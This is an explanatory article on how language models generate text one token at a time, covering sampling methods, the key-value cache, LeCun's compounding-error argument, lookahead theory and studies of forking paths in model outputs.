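# How language models generate text token by token, and what they can know of their own output

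## How a language model writes one token at a time

A large language model is a neural network that takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run this kind of network in a loop. Each time, a separate procedure draws one token using these probabilities, the software adds it to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text. Engineers call this process autoregressive because each new token depends on all those before it.

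The loop limits what a model can know of its own output, but less than people often infer. They reason that because a model picks one word at a time, nothing in it settles how a half-written sentence will end, and it can judge its words only after writing them. Finding the actual limits requires going through the steps in some detail.

### From text to probabilities

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each with a number. Common words usually have their own token, while rare words are split into several. Developers often build the vocabulary by byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new unit until the vocabulary reaches the size they want. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a vocabulary of 100,258 tokens.

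The tokens then go into the network. Most current language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and another operation transforms each vector separately. The vector at a given token and layer is called a hidden state. In the standard version of the original transformer, each hidden state had 512 numbers, and the part that wrote the translation had six layers. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass.

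At the end of the pass the network converts the hidden state of the last token into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the results:

p(i) = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

Here sᵢ is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, which the operator sets. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is" and, for simplicity, that the vocabulary has only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0.

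| Next token | Score | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 2 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Sydney | 1 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Melbourne | 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

A low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely token, and a high temperature spreads it more evenly across the tokens. Temperature never changes the tokens' ranking or reduces any token's probability to exactly zero. The resulting probabilities form the next-token distribution.

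The probability of a whole text follows from these distributions by the chain rule:

p(x₁ … xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

If a model gives the first token a probability of 0.5, the second 0.4 given the first, and the third 0.9 given the first two, the three-token text has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18. This rule is exact for every distribution over texts, so writing from left to right does not in itself prevent a model from producing any text. However, Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) caution in *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* that the formula does not specify how much computation each probability takes. To predict the next token well, a network may have to work out a good deal about what comes after it.

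### Drawing the token

The forward pass produces a probability for each token in the vocabulary, and the software then picks one. The simplest method, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token, so in the example it writes "Canberra" every time. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so at temperature 1 about a quarter of the replies would name Sydney. The software then appends the chosen token to the text and starts the next pass. It stops when the chosen token is a special end token, which is part of the vocabulary and gets its probability in the same way as the others.

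Greedy decoding does not always find the most probable text. For example, a model might give token A a probability of 0.6 and token B 0.4, while the best continuation has a probability of 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding picks A and ends with a text of probability 0.30, though starting with B would have given 0.36. Beam search reduces this problem by extending several partial texts at once and keeping the most probable ones.

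High probability is a poor guide to good prose. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, the opening of a news story about unicorns in the Andes. Beam search with 32 candidates soon began repeating the name of a Mexican university over and over. With 64 or more candidates, it stopped immediately after the opening. Sampling from the full distribution instead produced a wandering passage about "Bolivian Cavalleros".

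Holtzman and colleagues trace the second failure to the tail of the distribution, tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together hold too much of the probability. If unsuitable tokens held only 1 per cent of the probability at each step, a passage of 200 tokens would contain at least one of them about 87 times in 100. Their remedy was nucleus sampling, now usually called top-p sampling. At each step the software ranks the tokens, keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold p, rescales those probabilities to sum to 1, and draws from the set. With p at 0.9 and temperature at 1, the example keeps Canberra and Sydney (0.67 + 0.24 = 0.91), rescales them to about 0.73 and 0.27, and drops Melbourne. The set may shrink to a single token when that token has nearly all the probability, or hold a thousand when many words would fit. Finlayson, Koller and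 colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, later gave a theoretical justification by proving that cutting off tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every token drawn has a nonzero probability in the language the model approximates.

The software around the network applies temperature and top-p, and it draws the random number that selects Sydney over Canberra. This happens after the forward pass that gave the two cities probabilities of 0.67 and 0.24, so the hidden states from that pass are the same whichever city the software picks. The network receives the choice only as an input token at the start of the next pass. Its hidden states could in principle encode the choice in advance under greedy decoding, where the scores determine it, but under sampling they can encode at most the probabilities.

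### What one step leaves for the next

One position in the text can affect another only through attention. For each token, the network computes three vectors, called the query, key and value. According to *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026), the query specifies the information sought, the key describes what a token offers, and the value is the content it contributes. The network multiplies the current token's query with each key to get a score, then applies softmax to turn the scores into weights. It uses these weights to average the values, so tokens whose keys best match the query contribute most.

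In a model that writes text, attention runs in one direction only. Vaswani and colleagues set the attention score of every later position to minus infinity, which softmax converts to a weight of zero. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) states formally that under this causal attention, the hidden state at position t depends only on tokens 1 to t. The network therefore did its computation at "Australia" without the word that came next, and it does not redo that computation later. The basic loop also does not change tokens it has already written. A model that has written "Sydney" can add that this was a mistake, but "Sydney" stays in the text, and every later pass conditions on it.

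Because the hidden states of earlier tokens never change, the software stores their keys and values in a key-value cache, and each new pass reads them instead of recomputing them. Later passes can therefore use results computed in earlier passes as well as the text itself. For example, if the network worked out at the start of a line of verse which rhyme should end it, the cached vectors could hold that result, and the pass for every later token in the line could use it.

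The cache can store computed results, but it cannot store a choice of ending that the earlier tokens did not already determine. Magarshak (2026), in *Sequential KV Cache Compression via Probabilistic Language Tries*, states as a lemma that, with fixed weights and no random element in the forward pass, the cached vectors at position i are a deterministic function of tokens 1 to i, so the cache contains no information beyond the tokens themselves. *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026) relies on the same property in proposing that a publisher run a document through a model once and supply the resulting cache to others who use exactly the same model and number format. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) supports the claim with experiments in which removing the cache and recomputing everything from the text at each step produced the same tokens under greedy decoding on every model tested.

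The hidden states also determine the text. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that, under certain conditions, different texts give a transformer different hidden states. They ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two texts with the same hidden states, and they built an algorithm that recovers the exact text from the hidden states. Text and hidden states therefore carry the same information in different forms. The form matters because a hidden state may make explicit what the text only implies, as "144" makes explicit what "12 × 12" implies.

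An ordinary computer program doesn't have this restriction. It can draw a short random seed, keep it in memory, and derive a long string from it, so the end of the string is fixed before the first character appears. Arnon and colleagues model token generation as a sequence of steps. Each step can reread everything written so far, but it can use the randomness from an earlier step only if the system explicitly passes it on. A standard language model passes on only the chosen token.

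Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) tested this limit in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*. The host in Hangman has to think of a word, keep it secret and answer guesses consistently. Suppose the board shows "_at", "cat" and "hat" are both still possible, and the player guesses C. The host must fill in the letter if the word is "cat" and reject it if the word is "hat". But a chat model that receives only the visible conversation has the same input in both cases, so it produces the same distribution over replies, which cannot meet both requirements. Baldelli and colleagues prove the general version of this and then test it. After four turns they copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch they asked the model to reveal its word, and in the others they asked whether the word was a particular candidate that fitted the board. To pass, a model had to confirm the word it had revealed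 and reject the rest.

Four open-weight models, playing 50 games each, passed in 2 to 12 per cent of games when they had only the visible conversation. They passed in 82 to 98 per cent when the researchers kept the models' hidden reasoning text from turn to turn, since the chosen word could be written there. A written record makes consistency possible but does not ensure it. In a second task, where the model played a patient with an undisclosed illness, one of the four passed only 16 per cent of the time even with its reasoning kept. Without its reasoning, that model had often revealed the illness.

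A model would play Hangman consistently if its weights led it from that conversation to "cat" on every run, because the word would follow from the tokens. The loop does prevent a model from silently making a choice that could have gone either way and then keeping to it. Similarly, the ending of a half-written sentence can be settled in advance only as far as the fixed weights and the text so far determine it. If two endings both still have a substantial probability, there is no hidden record of which one will appear, because that depends on later draws.

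In commercial services, the description "a function of the tokens" is true only up to small numerical differences. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that models served over the internet can give different replies to the same prompt even at temperature 0, the setting for greedy decoding, where the replies should in theory be identical. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the post's explanation that the number of requests the hardware processes together varies with the load on the server, which affects the arithmetic. These differences come from other people's traffic and give a model no way to store a decision.

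### Training on human text, writing from its own

Developers first train a network to predict text that people have written, which produces a base model. Causal attention makes this efficient because the network can predict the next token at every position of a document in a single pass without seeing the tokens it is predicting. Training compares each prediction with the token the human author used and adjusts the weights to make that token more probable. The next position always continues from the author's token, even if the network predicted a different one, so the network never has to continue from its own mistakes during this training.

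When a language model writes a reply, it predicts each new token from a context that includes the tokens it has already sampled. Holtzman and colleagues studied 5,000 passages generated by GPT-2 Large and found that the model assigned lower probability to text sampled from its full distribution than to human text. Their explanation is that a few unlikely tokens produce a context unlike the human writing the model learned from, which makes its later predictions worse. They also found feedback in the other direction, in which a phrase became more probable each time the text repeated it. GPT-2 Large is tiny by current standards, so these results are little guide to how severe such failures are in today's models, but any model that writes this way is exposed to the same feedback.

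Assistants such as ChatGPT are post-trained models. Developers start with a base model and train it further on examples of good replies. Next, the model writes its own replies. Developers score these using human raters, a second network that imitates the raters, or an automatic check of the answer, and adjust the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. This second stage exposes the model to text it has written itself, which narrows the gap between training and use. Post-training changes the weights and therefore the probabilities, sometimes drastically, but the model still generates text in the same loop, one token at a time.

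Many recent models also write a reasoning trace, a stretch of working text, before the reply that the user reads. The model generates the trace in the same loop, one token at a time, and can use it as a draft because attention can reach all of it when the model writes the reply. The Hangman results indicate that the trace is also the only place where a model can record a free choice without showing it to the user. Baldelli and colleagues note that standard chat interfaces discard the trace between turns.

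### Before, during and after writing

A model can know different things about its output before, during and after writing it. Before it writes an answer, it has the prompt and the hidden states the network has computed over the prompt. If a user asks whether it will get the capital of Australia right, any informed reply has to come from those. As the model writes, later passes can also use the tokens already written, and each sampled token rules out some possible endings. Once the answer is complete, all of it is part of the input, and the model can attend to every word of it, just as it can to the user's words.

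If someone else had typed the same answer into the same place in the conversation, the hidden states would be the same, apart from the small numerical differences mentioned above. They don't record whether the software drew a token from the model's own distribution. They may contain evidence of how probable the token was given the text before it, from which the token's origin might be inferred in a later pass.

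A model that works out "Canberra" in its reasoning trace has the answer in writing after the trace but before the reply begins. Experiments on what a model knows in advance therefore have to specify whether they mean before the trace or before the reply.

Researchers also have to specify what counts as knowing. A model may be able to state a fact about its coming words, or its hidden states may contain the fact even though the model can't report it. To look for such facts in the hidden states, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes hidden states as input and predicts some property, such as whether the coming answer will be correct. A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain the information, but not that the network uses it to write. To test that, researchers have to change the hidden states during generation and see whether the text changes.

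## What theory says about looking ahead

A language model gives probabilities for one token at a time, but the right probabilities often depend on what will follow that token. For example, the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the next word. The model therefore needs some information about words it has not yet written, though it does not have to fix a particular ending in advance.

### One word as a sum over endings

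Suppose a model is continuing the text "Someone who handles financial records is", and only three endings are possible: "an accountant" with a probability of 0.6, "a bookkeeper" with 0.3 and "an auditor" with 0.1. The article comes first. Accountant and auditor both need "an", so "an" has a probability of 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7, and "a" has the remaining 0.3. The same addition works for any next token w:

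p(w | text so far) = Σ p(w, c | text so far)

The sum runs over every continuation c that could follow w. A model that used the general frequency of English articles instead of the nouns would wrongly give "a" a much higher probability than "an" here.

The software now draws the article. If it draws "an", the probability of "accountant" rises to 0.6 / 0.7 = 0.86 and that of "auditor" to 0.14. If it draws "a", the sentence ends in "bookkeeper", even though "accountant" was the most likely ending. This is not an error, because a correct model should write "bookkeeper" three times in ten. Before the draw, the probabilities for the article already reflect all three nouns, but nothing determines which noun will appear.

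The sampling rule also affects the endings. The table compares different rules on the same model, first at the article and then at the noun.

| Sampling rule | accountant | bookkeeper | auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Top-p with p = 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At temperature 0.5, "bookkeeper" is less likely than the 0.20 it would have if the software could apply the temperature to whole endings. Its probability drops at the article, where "an" has the combined probability of two nouns. With the same network, greedy decoding fixes the ending before the article appears.

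### Getting the sum right without computing it

The weights and the sampling rule determine the probability of every possible ending, but the network doesn't necessarily compute these probabilities. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, there are about 10^100 continuations of 20 tokens, and no forward pass enumerates them. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes an autoregressive model as replacing the intractable calculation with a learned network.

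Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, work out what the scores of such a network have to contain. Their comparison is with an energy-based model, which gives a single score to a complete text. They prove that a next-token model defines the same distribution over texts if its score for each token has two parts:

q(text, w) = r(text, w) + V(text + w)

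Here r is the immediate score of adding w, and V is the value of everything that could follow. V is the logarithm of the sum of e^q over every possible next score q. If the complete endings in the accountant example have weights of 6, 3 and 1, and the articles have no immediate score of their own, then V is log(6 + 1) = 1.95 after "an" and log 3 = 1.10 after "a". Softmax turns these scores, which come entirely from what can follow each article, into probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3.

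Computing V directly takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the text, but a network can learn suitable scores from examples. If about seven in ten training sentences of this kind continue with "an", a network that matches those frequencies will give "an" a probability of about 0.7 without listing the possible endings. Blondel and colleagues prove that the best possible next-token predictor and the best possible scorer of complete texts define the same distribution. They checked this on tiny artificial languages for which they could compute the whole sum. A network that read each text in both directions and a network that saw only the preceding text at each point reached the same minimum error in training.

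The proof assumes functions flexible enough to fit the data perfectly, and it doesn't account for how hard they are to learn. Blondel and colleagues acknowledge that the next-token network's task is harder, because it must estimate the value of all possible futures from the past alone. They also show that, for texts of at most T tokens, the divergence between the model's distribution and the ideal one is at most 2T times the largest error in any score. If no score is off by more than 0.001, the divergence is at most 0.2 for texts of 100 tokens. The result shows that next-token prediction is compatible with looking ahead, but it doesn't show how well any particular network does it.

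### How much computation one token allows

A forward pass goes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps can each depend on the one before. A longer text gives attention more vectors to read, but the network processes them in parallel, so the longest chain of dependent steps stays the same. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, is the best-known critic of the autoregressive approach. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) listed this fixed number of steps among the weaknesses of language models. Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, in *Thinking into the Future*, likewise object that a model uses one forward pass for every token, although some tokens need more work than others.

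Suppose a prompt gives a starting number and a rule for turning one number into the next, and asks whether the number is even after 500 applications of the rule. If the reply has to begin with "Yes" or "No", the correct distribution puts all the probability on one of them. Unless the rule has a shortcut, a network with 100 layers that applies the rule once per layer can't compute the answer in a single pass, so the best it can do is spread its probability over both words. The sum over continuations has a definite value here, but the network can't compute it before producing the first word.

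A model can overcome this limit by writing more tokens. When the software appends a token, it feeds a result from the last layer back into the first, and the next pass can continue from it. A model that writes the intermediate numbers in a reasoning trace can work through all 500 applications before it begins its reply. The fixed depth therefore limits what a model can work out by writing much less than what it can anticipate before it writes anything.

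### LeCun's argument from accumulating errors

LeCun also argued in his Harvard lecture that long answers are bound to go wrong. Let e be the probability that any one token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.01, the chance of a correct answer is 0.37 for 100 tokens, 0.13 for 200 and about 0.00004 for 1,000. Halving the error rate only doubles the length at which this chance falls to one half, from 69 tokens to about 138. In his slides, LeCun calls the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he says that people plan what they are going to say, whereas a model produces one token after another "without planning the answer".

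The formula assumes that errors are independent, equally likely at every position, and impossible to correct. LeCun acknowledges the independence assumption. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes slides from September 2025 that repeat the formula with the words "assuming independence of errors". Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, reports that LeCun called this a strong assumption in the Fridman interview. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and treats whether the assumptions hold as an empirical question about systems in which a separate checker guides the model.

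Whether an error is final depends partly on what counts as a correct answer. "The capital is Sydney. No, it is Canberra" contains a wrong word but ends with the right city. If a grader accepts this answer, writing "Sydney" did not take the text outside the set of correct answers, so e must be smaller than the rate of wrong words. A commenter on the forum post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* similarly objected that models that reason in writing sometimes reach a wrong answer, revise it and end with a right one, so the probability of error can fall as the text gets longer.

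A model has to learn to recover in this way. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning*, argue that training on human text never teaches a model to handle its own compounding errors. They say reinforcement learning, the stage of post-training that scores the model's own replies, fixes this. LeCun's assumption that a model can't recover from its errors may therefore fit a base model better than a post-trained one.

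Another participant in the forum discussion defended a different version of the argument, in which even a slight difference between a model's distribution and that of human text builds up over a long passage. If the average difference in log probability is 0.01 per token, then after 1,000 tokens the model's text is typically about e¹⁰, or 22,000, times more probable under the model than under the human distribution. The model then has to continue from text unlike anything in its training. The post's author replied that this buildup happens with any two distributions that differ, including those of two competent writers with different habits. A passage can be very improbable as human writing and still be coherent and true.

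Dependence between errors can also make matters worse than the formula suggests. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) offers a simple model in which each earlier error raises the failure rate of later steps:

qₜ ≈ q̄ (1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹

Here q̄ is the failure rate when everything so far is correct, and c is the strength of the effect. With q̄ = 0.01 and c = 0.02, the failure rate at step 100 is about 0.07. The chance of completing all 100 steps without an error is 0.37, because q̄ applies until the first mistake, but errors become more frequent after that. The formula is a qualitative sketch, and the paper does not fit it to data. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) borrows bounds from research on machines that imitate an expert. Over T steps with an average error of ε, the total error lies between εT, if errors do not build on each other, and a worst case that grows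 with εT². For 100 steps and an average error of 0.01, these expressions equal 1 and 100, so theory alone leaves a wide range.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, question the assumption that every position is equally risky. They distinguish key tokens, such as factual claims and logical operators, from tokens that grammar and the surrounding text largely determine. With k key tokens among n, their formula is

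P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ · (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where e_non, the error rate of the other tokens, is close to zero. If a text has 20 key tokens with an error rate of 0.01, its chance of being correct is about 0.82 however many other tokens it contains.

This reply works only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text, as Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesize. Their evidence includes a measurement that about 9 per cent of tokens in natural text depend on distant context. If that share stayed constant as texts grew longer, the chance of a correct text would still decay exponentially, though more slowly, to 0.40 at 1,000 tokens and about 0.0001 at 10,000. They concede that nobody has yet measured all the quantities in their formula on one benchmark. LeCun's formula does not establish that long answers must fail, but they can avoid the decay it predicts only if the error rate falls along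 the text or the model can repair its mistakes.

Even if LeCun were right about long answers, models might still look ahead. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, point out that accumulating errors would show only that a model fails to carry out a plan while writing. The model might still predict a token that fits a good plan at each step, and a program that checked the text and backtracked after mistakes could then produce text that follows the plan.

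### Whether training teaches a model to look ahead

Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that teacher forcing, a training method in which the network always sees the correct earlier tokens, can reveal so much of the answer that the network never learns to plan.

They designed a path-finding task to test this. The prompt lists arrows between numbered points, in random order, and names a start and a goal. Several separate paths lead from the start, and only one reaches the goal. For example, the arrows might be 12→31, 5→40, 40→7 and 5→12, with 5 as the start and 7 as the goal. The correct reply is 5, 40, 7. Choosing 40 over 12 requires looking ahead, but the task is easy when worked backwards, because only one arrow leads to 7, and it comes from 40.

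Teacher forcing makes this solution hard to learn. When the network has to predict 7, it has already received 5 and 40, so it only needs to find the arrow that leaves 40. This shortcut works for every point after the first choice. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its trainer. Once the network has learned the shortcut, it can learn to search backwards only from the first choice, which gives very little guidance. A search that gets all but one step right still leads to the wrong point, so it earns no more credit than a wrong guess. If the search takes five steps and each step has ten candidate operations, there are 100,000 combinations to try.

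The experiments used three models: GPT-2 Large, a small transformer with no previous training, and Mamba, a network with a different design. The researchers trained each on 200,000 examples until it fitted them perfectly, then tested it on new graphs of the same shape. When d paths led out from the start, the models found the right one about 1/d of the time (50 per cent with two paths, 20 per cent with five), no better than picking at random. The researchers also placed a randomly chosen first step in the reply. In almost all settings, the models then followed that path to its end nearly every time, whether or not it led to the goal, as expected if they had learned the shortcut.

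The same networks did far better when the researchers trained them to write the path backwards, from goal to start. Even the small transformer could then learn the task. Its design therefore allowed it to follow the arrows backwards, but it had not learned from the earlier training to do so internally before writing the first step. Training the models to predict the whole path without seeing its correct beginning also worked on some of the easier graphs.

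Blondel and colleagues respond that the best possible next-token predictor would still look ahead on this task, so the difficulty is in training a model to reach that optimum. Their proof is therefore compatible with the path-finding result, which concerns what training finds. How far the failure extends to ordinary text is less clear. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that a model trained on novels could learn to write a resolution from the conflict and backstory without learning to plan the backstory before the conflict, but they did not test this. Their task is unusual in giving no credit for a partly correct search, whereas a model learning to choose between "a" and "an" can improve a little with every profession it learns. They also note that their models could not write intermediate steps before the first choice. A model with a reasoning trace could write the path backwards there and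 then copy it in the right order.

In a later paper, *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) examine when errors should grow with length at all. They measure the distance between the distribution over whole texts that a model generates and the distribution it is supposed to learn. If some setting of the weights reproduces the target distribution exactly, next-token training with enough examples gets close to it, and the bound on the distance does not depend on the length of the text.

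The guarantee fails if no setting of the weights reproduces the target, a condition called misspecification. This can happen when a network of limited size has to model everything people write on the internet. Rohatgi and colleagues construct cases in which the best available weights give a squared distance of at most ε², but next-token training chooses weights whose squared distance grows in proportion to ε² times the length, up to a ceiling. With ε² = 0.001 and a length of 500 tokens, the squared distance after training is about 0.5 instead of 0.001, ignoring a constant factor. In these cases, the same network design could model whole texts much better than it does after next-token training.

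They prove that any training objective that sums a separate loss for each token has this weakness in the worst case. Another statistical method avoids it in principle but requires too much computation to be practical. They also show that, for a simplified class of models and under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can do much better. These results strengthen LeCun's concern about length, but the problem they identify comes from training a limited network rather than from writing one token at a time. Because the results describe worst cases, they do not show how much error any existing model accumulates.

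### Different computations behind the same probabilities

In the accountant example, two networks could both give "an" a probability of 0.7 but compute it differently. One might have learned that "an" often follows "financial records is", without any representation of accountants. The other might identify "accountant" as a likely noun and choose the article to fit. The sum over continuations is the same for both networks, and the theorems above apply equally to both, because they concern probabilities, not how a network computes them.

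Rewording the prompt only partly tests whether a network is relying on a memorised phrase. A network that had memorised one phrase would probably fail on "The person who keeps the firm's ledgers is", while one that worked from the upcoming noun might succeed. But a large network can store many associations, and it might succeed on a new wording by using one that the researchers had not thought of.

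The same difficulty came up with a model built to look ahead explicitly, described in *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023). The model samples possible continuations and processes them before choosing its next token. It outperformed ordinary transformers with more parameters on several tasks, but for some tasks the researchers could not rule out that the gain came from the extra computation rather than the content of the continuations. An ordinary model does not write out possible continuations, so to learn whether "accountant" influences the choice of "an", researchers have to find a trace of the noun in the hidden states, remove it and see whether the article changes.

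## Restarting generation to see how open the ending is

Researchers can measure how open an ending is without looking inside the network. They stop a text at a chosen token, let the model continue it many times, and count how often each ending appears. In the earlier example, "Someone who handles financial records is" would lead to "accountant" in about 60 of 100 continuations. If the text also included "an", the count would rise to about 86, and the difference measures how far that one token settled the ending.

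The weights and the sampling rule already determine the probability of each ending, and the counts estimate it. If an ending has probability p, the estimate from S independent continuations has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/S). For p = 0.5, that is 0.09 with 30 continuations and 0.016 with 1,000.

### Answers that change at one token

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, restarted replies by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old, at every token. The model first answered about 30 questions from each of seven tasks, using greedy decoding. At each position in a reply, the researchers listed up to ten tokens with a probability of at least 5 per cent and generated 30 continuations from each. A second model then extracted the final answer from every continuation. Analysing one reply took about a million tokens.

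The result at each position t is an outcome distribution, which gives the probability of each final answer:

oₜ = Σ p(w | text before t) · oₜ,w

Here oₜ,w is the distribution of final answers after token w. Because oₜ is an average of these distributions, sampling can rarely overturn a nearly settled answer. If 95 per cent of continuations end in answer A, the chance that a sampled text ever reaches a point where 40 per cent or fewer of continuations end in A is at most 0.05 / 0.6, or about 8 per cent.

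Even greedy decoding can switch from the most likely answer to a wrong one at a single token. In one question, GPT-3.5 had to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972 who had appeared in a certain film. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most common outcome of restarted generations until token 34, where the greedy reply continued with "Mia". After that, nearly all continuations ended in Mia Sara, who was born on 19 June 1967. Replacing "Mia" with "Robin" led to completely different outcomes. An estimate of the model's confidence would have been about 40 per cent at the first token and close to 100 per cent at the last.

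To find such jumps automatically, Bigelow and colleagues reduced each outcome distribution to a single number, its distance from the distribution at the first token. They fitted straight-line segments to the resulting curve and looked for change points, positions where the level or slope shifts abruptly. They counted a reply as having a change point if the data favoured at least one over none by a factor of more than nine.

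They also calculated a survival rate, the chance of getting through the whole reply without drawing a token that greatly changes the outcome distribution. They set the threshold for a great change at a distance of 0.6, roughly the distance between a 50–50 split and a 92–8 split. Even a 1 per cent risk at each of 150 tokens leaves a survival rate of only 0.22.

| Task | Replies with a change point | Average survival rate |
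|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip (tracking a coin) | 0% | 0.20 |
| LastLetter (joining the last letters of names) | 63% | 0.30 |
| AQuA (multiple-choice mathematics) | 30% | 0.33 |
| GSM8k (mathematical word problems) | 27% | 0.18 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 43% | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA (questions needing several facts) | 32% | 0.26 |
| StoryCloze (stories with two possible endings) | 7% | 0.27 |

On average across the tasks, 29 per cent of replies had a change point. In most of the others, the model stayed confident in one answer throughout. The survival rates suggest less stability because they also count alternatives to the tokens in the greedy reply. A text can still reach the same answer after a fork, so the survival rate is not the chance of reaching that answer.

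Some forks came where the reply first stated a result, such as the first digit of an acceleration in a physics question, and others came at punctuation. In a word problem about electricity use, GPT-3.5 had written "weekly consumption" and could continue with an opening bracket or with "by". The most common final answer was $3,528 after the bracket and $504 after "by". The first amount is seven times the second, so the two continuations may have treated the days of the week differently. Both are wrong, and the correct answer, 21, was the most probable outcome at the start of the reply but later disappeared from the distribution.

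Bigelow and colleagues suggest that people usually plan what they say to some degree, whereas language models may decide as they go. A storyteller who accidentally says "hole" instead of "hotel" will not normally move the story into a hole, but a model might. The fork at the bracket fits this suggestion but does not rule out preparation, because the network could have represented both calculations before the bracket and the draw could then have selected one.

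### Separating forks from sampling noise

With only 30 continuations per token, chance makes the outcome curves jagged. Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, measured how much of the curves' movement is noise. They ran two models with 8 billion parameters, Llama 3 8B Instruct and a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on 100 multiple-choice questions. They generated 200 continuations for each probable token, restarting Llama at every token and the reasoning model at every sentence. For two questions they increased this to 1,000. The main dataset contained 1.77 billion tokens.

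The difference between separate batches of continuations from the same point shrank almost exactly in proportion to 1/√S, where S is the number of continuations per batch, as pure sampling noise would. With hundreds of continuations, the curves became flat or drifted slowly, apart from a few sharp jumps. Most tokens therefore affect the answer less than they appear to in small samples, but the large jumps are real.

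This pattern makes it possible to get a good estimate from fewer continuations. A program first finds the jumps, then averages the counts at neighbouring positions between them, giving nearer positions more weight. With 30 continuations at every fourth token, this smoothing improved the estimate as much as running 3.3 times as many continuations would have. With five, it was equivalent to running five times as many, and with 100 it gave no benefit. The method is weakest at the forks. Restarting at every sixteenth token instead of every fourth raised the error near forks from about 0.07 to 0.16, and at the largest forks smoothing was slightly worse than using the raw counts.

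The program's uncertainty ranges are also too narrow. On the questions used to develop it, its 90 per cent intervals contained the reference value only 48 to 64 per cent of the time. According to the paper, an AI agent called Silico carried out the research and wrote the first draft under human direction. The findings cover short multiple-choice reasoning by two small models, so the results could differ for longer reasoning traces.

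### Uncertain tokens in reasoning traces

A much cheaper measure comes from the next-token distribution itself. Its entropy expresses how spread out the probabilities are:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy is 0 when one token is certain and 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely. The earlier distribution over Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne at temperature 1 has an entropy of 0.83.

In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) calculated the entropy of more than a million tokens that Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B wrote while solving problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Just over half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, which means that one candidate had nearly all the probability. Only 20 per cent had an entropy above 0.672, close to that of a coin toss. The tokens with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however", "since" and "suppose", which often begin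 a new step of reasoning. Those with the lowest were mostly word endings and pieces of code or formulas.

Wang and colleagues call the high-entropy tokens "forking tokens", but the answer does not always depend on which token is chosen at these points. An even choice between "big" and "large" has an entropy of 0.69 and may not affect the answer. A choice with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 has an entropy of only 0.20, yet the less likely token could reverse the answer. Finding out whether a choice affects the answer requires generating continuations from both tokens.

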